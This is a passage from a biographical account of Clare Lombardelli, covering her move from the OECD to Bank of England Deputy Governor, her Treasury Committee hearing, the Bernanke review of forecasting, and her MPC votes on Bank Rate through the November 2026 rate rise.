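Lombardelli said economists already used AI widely to analyse data but had only begun to experiment with generative AI. Many used it to write code, and a few institutions had tried it for forecasting, though not extensively. She expected this to change and said she would be "very surprised" if forecasting did not look very different in ten years. She would not say how, because she thought people who tried to predict it would "struggle to be accurate", and she compared the question to guessing the uses of the personal computer when it first came out.

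She also told MPs that AI would ultimately transform the whole economy. Filippucci and colleagues agreed that it could be a general-purpose technology but were more guarded about its effect on productivity. She was closer to their position in her May editorial, where she called AI a "welcome and much needed opportunity" to raise productivity and said countries would need education, training and strong competition policy to spread the benefits.

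Her written answers, dated 27 March 2024, were more specific about the Bank. She would share responsibility for data there, and she wanted to consider how AI, including generative AI, "could and should change" the Bank's use of data, analysis and modelling. She did not commit the Bank to any particular system.

Lombardelli thought AI could give customers better financial services at lower cost, but she also saw dangers. Firms with many customers collect more data, which could make it hard for new competitors to enter the market. If many firms relied on the same few models, they might also all buy or sell at once and make market swings worse. She wanted countries to work together on these risks. In the UK, she said the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, should keep watching them and recommend new regulation if necessary.

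### Departure

The OECD announced on 29 February 2024 that Pereira, who had filled in before Lombardelli arrived, would succeed her. He was Portugal's Minister for Economy and Employment from 2011 to 2013 and then ran the OECD's country studies for most of the following decade. He took over on 1 June 2024, thirteen months after she started and one month before she joined the Bank.

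## Deputy Governor for Monetary Policy since July 2024

On 29 February 2024, the day the OECD named Pereira as her successor, Jeremy Hunt announced that Lombardelli would return to the Bank of England, where she had started her career. She would replace Ben Broadbent, who had been Deputy Governor for Monetary Policy since 2014. The King appoints deputy governors on the recommendation of the Prime Minister and the Chancellor. He had already approved her appointment, according to the Bank of England's *Clare Lombardelli appointed as Deputy Governor for Monetary Policy* (2024).

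MPs examined the choice only after that. The Treasury Committee questions new deputy governors before they start work, but it cannot veto them. It considers whether they are professionally competent for the job and personally independent.

Lombardelli answered the committee's written questionnaire on 27 March and gave evidence on 16 April. The six MPs at the hearing were satisfied on both counts. They agreed their report the same day, with no recorded dissent, and the Treasury Committee published it on 17 April. She took office on 1 July for a term that ends on 30 June 2029, and she told the committee she intended to serve the full term.

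### Duties of the office

As Deputy Governor for Monetary Policy, Lombardelli has one of the nine votes on the MPC. Five members hold senior posts at the Bank and four come from outside. She had previously attended MPC meetings for five years as the Treasury's non-voting representative. She also sits on the Financial Policy Committee and the Court of Directors, the Bank's board.

She is in charge of the Bank's research and its monetary analysis, which includes the economic forecast. According to her Bank of England biography, she also runs the Centre for Central Banking Studies, which gives technical help to central banks abroad. She shares responsibility for data with the Chief Operating Officer and for international work with the Deputy Governor for Financial Stability.

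Andrew Bailey, the Governor, runs the Bank and chairs the MPC. His vote counts the same as Lombardelli's, but he also has a casting vote if the committee ties. Huw Pill, the Bank's Chief Economist, also votes on the committee. His post is junior to Lombardelli's and belongs to the part of the Bank she leads. She had been the senior economist at both the Treasury and the OECD.

A good part of the hearing was about her seat on the Financial Policy Committee. Angela Eagle asked about hedge funds, insurers and other non-bank financial firms, and suggested that they had grown because the rules on banks were stricter. Lombardelli disagreed. She thought customers wanted different financial services, but she accepted that these firms' links with banks created risks. She preferred to regulate them through international agreements, but said the Bank could act alone if necessary.

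### Why she did not join the Prudential Regulation Committee

Broadbent had also sat on the Prudential Regulation Committee, which oversees the Bank's supervision of banks and insurers. Harriett Baldwin, the Treasury Committee's chair, noticed that the announcement did not mention this seat. On 4 March she asked the Governor whether Lombardelli would take it and, if not, why not (Baldwin, 2024, *Appointment of a new Deputy Governor of the Bank of England*).

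The seat does not come with her job because, as Bailey (2024) explained in his reply two days later, the law has the Governor choose one member of the committee, with the Chancellor's approval. Before 2017 the Court had filled places on the committee's predecessor, and one of its choices was Minouche Shafik, then Deputy Governor for Markets and Banking. Bailey had not yet decided who should succeed Broadbent in the seat, and said he would consider the mix of people on the committee and the workloads of the Bank's senior executives.

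When Baldwin raised the matter again at the hearing, Lombardelli said that she would have her "hands full" with the Bernanke review and could contribute more there. This fits Bailey's remark about workloads. In January 2025 Bailey appointed Andrea Enria, who had led banking supervision at the European Central Bank, to the Prudential Regulation Committee (Bank of England, *Andrea Enria appointed to the Prudential Regulation Committee*, 2025). Enria probably took Broadbent's old seat, since the Governor has only one to fill. If so, Bailey may also have wanted a specialist in supervision.

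### Groupthink and independence

John Baron, a Conservative MP, asked the sharpest questions on 16 April. He thought the Bank's leaders were too alike. Dave Ramsden, already a deputy governor, had preceded Lombardelli as the Treasury's Chief Economic Adviser. Jon Cunliffe, who had recently left the Bank, had also spent most of his career at the Treasury. Lombardelli was replacing Broadbent, the only serving deputy governor with a substantial career outside the Treasury, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Baron feared that their similar backgrounds would encourage groupthink and blur the line between the Treasury and the Bank.

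Baron thought groupthink had already done damage. Inflation was about 6% and rising when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and in his view the Bank had been "well behind the curve" in raising interest rates. Lombardelli did not agree. She said that in late 2021 much of the inflation came from supply problems that looked temporary, and nobody knew what would happen to the million or so people leaving furlough. She called the MPC's decisions reasonable given the risks at the time. Baron told her he had hoped for fresh thinking and was not hearing it.

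Lombardelli replied that the law and the wider policy framework protect the Bank's independence, whatever jobs its officials held before. She said that only two of the nine MPC members would have worked at the Treasury, and that moves from the finance ministry to the central bank are common in other countries. This is a good answer to the fear that ministers might influence interest rates through former colleagues.

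Her answer on groupthink was less complete. She pointed to the four outside members of the MPC, and to Catherine Mann, who had worked at an investment bank. She added that "not everyone from the Treasury is the same" and that, as a woman, she was not a typical economist. But Baron was talking mainly about the Governor and his deputies, who lead the staff as well as voting, and the backgrounds of other MPC members did not address that concern. The Treasury Committee wrote in its report that the Governor and his deputies would all have spent "the bulk of their careers" at the same three institutions.

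Lombardelli did accept that economics in general had a problem with groupthink. She wanted to address it in the Bank's daily work by asking which data staff used and whether they felt comfortable disagreeing. Her 2002 experiment gives a reason to take the problem seriously, because committee members cannot cancel out one another's mistakes if they all tend to make the same ones.

Lombardelli's written defence of the Bank's forecasts has a similar weakness. She cited a study by Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, which found that the errors in ten central banks' inflation forecasts for 2021 and 2022 were very similar, after allowing for how much inflation normally varied in each economy. She was not surprised, because central banks use broadly similar models. The comparison shows that the Bank of England was not unusually bad at forecasting, but it also fits Baron's suspicion that people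 with similar training and tools miss the same things.

The MPs approved her all the same, and Baron was in the room when they agreed the report.

### The Bernanke review

The Court had commissioned the review in July 2023, when inflation was far above the Bank's earlier forecasts. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, published it four days before Lombardelli's hearing. She would be responsible for acting on its 12 recommendations.

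Bernanke found serious faults in the Bank's main forecasting model and in its software, which Baldwin called "horribly out of date". He recommended that the Bank replace or repair them, do more to keep skilled modellers, and study productivity, trade and labour supply more closely.

Bernanke also recommended changes to how the MPC explains its decisions. The Bank had long published its central forecast in "fan charts", with shaded bands around the forecast to show the range of likely outcomes. He recommended dropping these charts and giving the central forecast less prominence. He wanted the Bank to add alternative scenarios showing what would happen to inflation and interest rates if an important assumption proved wrong.

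Lombardelli had suggested something similar in March, before the review came out. She wrote that people concentrate on the central number in a forecast and overlook its assumptions, so the Bank might do more to show how different assumptions would change the result. At the hearing she rejected Baldwin's suggestion that policymakers had relied too heavily on models. She thought policymakers had given models less weight when the models began to fail, and that part of an economist's skill is knowing when to look elsewhere.

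Bernanke left one large question open, which was whether the MPC should publish its own forecast of Bank Rate. This would help households and firms to plan. Lombardelli saw three drawbacks:

- People might treat the forecast as a promise.
- The MPC might stick to it to protect its credibility, even when a different decision would be better.
- Nine separate forecasts, one from each member, could confuse everyone.

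In April 2024 she had not yet made up her mind, and said there was no consensus among economists or central banks on the best approach. She wrote that the MPC could usefully indicate a direction or rough timing in some circumstances.

In her first speech as Deputy Governor, on 25 November 2024, she explained how the MPC was starting to use scenarios and gave an example from her own thinking. Pay growth and inflation might keep falling towards normal levels, or they might stall, with inflation nearer 3% than 2%. She thought the two outcomes were about equally likely but was more worried about inflation stalling, because correcting it later could be damaging. She therefore wanted to lower interest rates gradually. Her argument depended on how much harm each outcome would do as well as how likely it was, so a central forecast alone could not have supported it. She spoke about uncertainty again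 in May 2025.

The most visible change came in November 2025, when the MPC began publishing a short statement by each member with the minutes of its meetings. Until then the minutes had mostly described the views of groups of members. The Bank also redesigned its quarterly *Monetary Policy Report* so that the central forecast no longer dominated it.

It is hard to tell whether any of this has improved policy. Lombardelli asked MPs to judge the reforms by what happened to inflation and output, with some allowance for shocks, rather than by the size of the forecast errors. Inflation was 3.5% in September 2026, well above the target, but a war had pushed up energy prices, so the result of her test depends on how much allowance one makes for that.

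### Votes on Bank Rate, 2024–2025

Bank Rate was 5.25% when Lombardelli joined the MPC. The table gives every change in the rate from then until early December 2026.

| Date | New Bank Rate | MPC vote | Lombardelli's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | 5% | 5–4 | Cut |
| 7 November 2024 | 4.75% | 8–1 | Cut |
| 6 February 2025 | 4.5% | 7–2; both dissenters wanted a larger cut | Cut |
| 8 May 2025 | 4.25% | 5–4; two wanted a larger cut, two no change | Cut |
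| 7 August 2025 | 4% | 5–4 | No change |
| 18 December 2025 | 3.75% | 5–4 | No change |
| 5 November 2026 | 4% | 8–1; the dissenter wanted a larger rise | Rise |

Her first vote was in August 2024, when the Monetary Policy Committee voted by five to four to cut Bank Rate from 5.25%. She had told MPs in April that she would watch pay and services prices, which depend more on the UK economy than the prices of energy and imported goods do. At the time, services inflation was 6.1% and private-sector pay was growing by about 6% a year.

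Lombardelli supported the first four interest rate cuts and opposed the next two, in August and December 2025. In August the MPC had to vote twice, for the first time in its history. Four members initially wanted a quarter-point cut, four wanted no change and one wanted a half-point cut. In the second vote, the member who had wanted a half-point cut voted for a quarter point, which gave that option a majority. Lombardelli voted for no change both times. Inflation had risen again during 2025, and she and the other three in the minority were more concerned than their colleagues that it would persist. The same four voted against the December cut.

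Bailey and Ramsden voted for both of these cuts. Lombardelli therefore disagreed with the Governor and with Ramsden, also a former Chief Economic Adviser to the Treasury, in two of the closest decisions of 2025. This is some evidence against Baron's fear that they would all think alike. However, the votes would not reveal a mistake that all nine members shared, because nobody would have voted against it.

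### The rate rise of November 2026

In 2024 Lombardelli explained to MPs how she would respond if something outside the MPC's control, such as an energy shock, raised inflation. A change in interest rates takes 18 to 24 months to have its full effect. If the shock will fade before then, as with a single rise in VAT, the MPC should not change rates, because doing so would only make output and inflation less stable. It can also respond slowly to a longer shock if there is good reason to expect that inflation will not spread. It must act more forcefully if people start to doubt that inflation will return to 2%.

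These rules came into use after the war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026 and energy prices rose sharply. In September three members of the MPC voted to raise Bank Rate and six to hold it at 3.75%. MPC member Megan Greene argued in October for acting before higher energy costs became entrenched in pay and prices, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England's Greene Questions Rate Restraint as Borrowing Holds Up* (2026).

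Popowicz's *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* (2026) reported that on 5 November the vote moved from 3–6 to 8–1 in favour of a quarter-point rise. Lombardelli voted with the majority. Mann, the only dissenter, wanted to go straight to 4.25%, so all nine members favoured a rise. The Bank expected inflation to reach about 5% by mid-2027, according to Xinhua's *Bank of England raises benchmark interest rate to 4 pct* (2026). The economy had also been stronger than expected, which made it easier for firms to pass on their energy costs.

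Lombardelli gave her reasons in a speech in London on 10 November. She said the energy shock had been larger and longer than expected, and there was little sign that underlying inflation was still easing. "The balance of risks to inflation remains to the upside," she said (EconoTimes, *BoE’s Lombardelli Sees UK Inflation Risks Rising as Energy Shock Persists*, 2026). Her vote was consistent with what she had told MPs in 2024, since a long shock leaves more time for inflation to spread.

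She also said the MPC would probably have good reason to raise Bank Rate again soon unless the data showed inflation weakening, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England's Lombardelli Signals Another Rate Rise Likely in Near Term* (2026). This was about as much guidance as she had thought useful in 2024. She told *The Guardian* that she had not decided how to vote in December but "wouldn't rule it out", EconoTimes reported. The Bank had meanwhile discouraged investors from expecting a rise to 5% by the end of 2027.

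The jobs market complicated the decision. Lombardelli described it as "low-hire, low-fire", according to *BoE deputy signals more hikes in ‘low-hire, low-fire’ dynamic* (Popowicz, 2026). Employers were keeping their staff but hiring few new people. The overall unemployment rate, 4.7% in the three months to August, therefore did not show how hard it was to find a first job. Young people made up about 40% of the unemployed, according to *Lombardelli says UK jobs market is cooling through weak hiring, not firing* (Financial News, 2026). *Bank of England warns youth jobs crisis risks leaving 'lasting scars'* (Norman, 2026) reports Lombardelli's concern about the long-term harm to them.

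Lombardelli gave more weight to inflation than to weak hiring, which would normally be a reason to keep interest rates down because it tends to slow pay growth and higher rates can make it worse. On 25 November she told the Treasury Committee that she saw a higher risk of "second-round effects", according to the German report *BoE-Mitglied Lombardelli sieht größeres Risiko einer Zweitrundeninflation* (2026). These occur when workers seek higher pay to cover their energy bills and firms raise other prices to cover their costs, so inflation continues after energy prices stop rising. The MPC is due to announce its next decision on 17 December.
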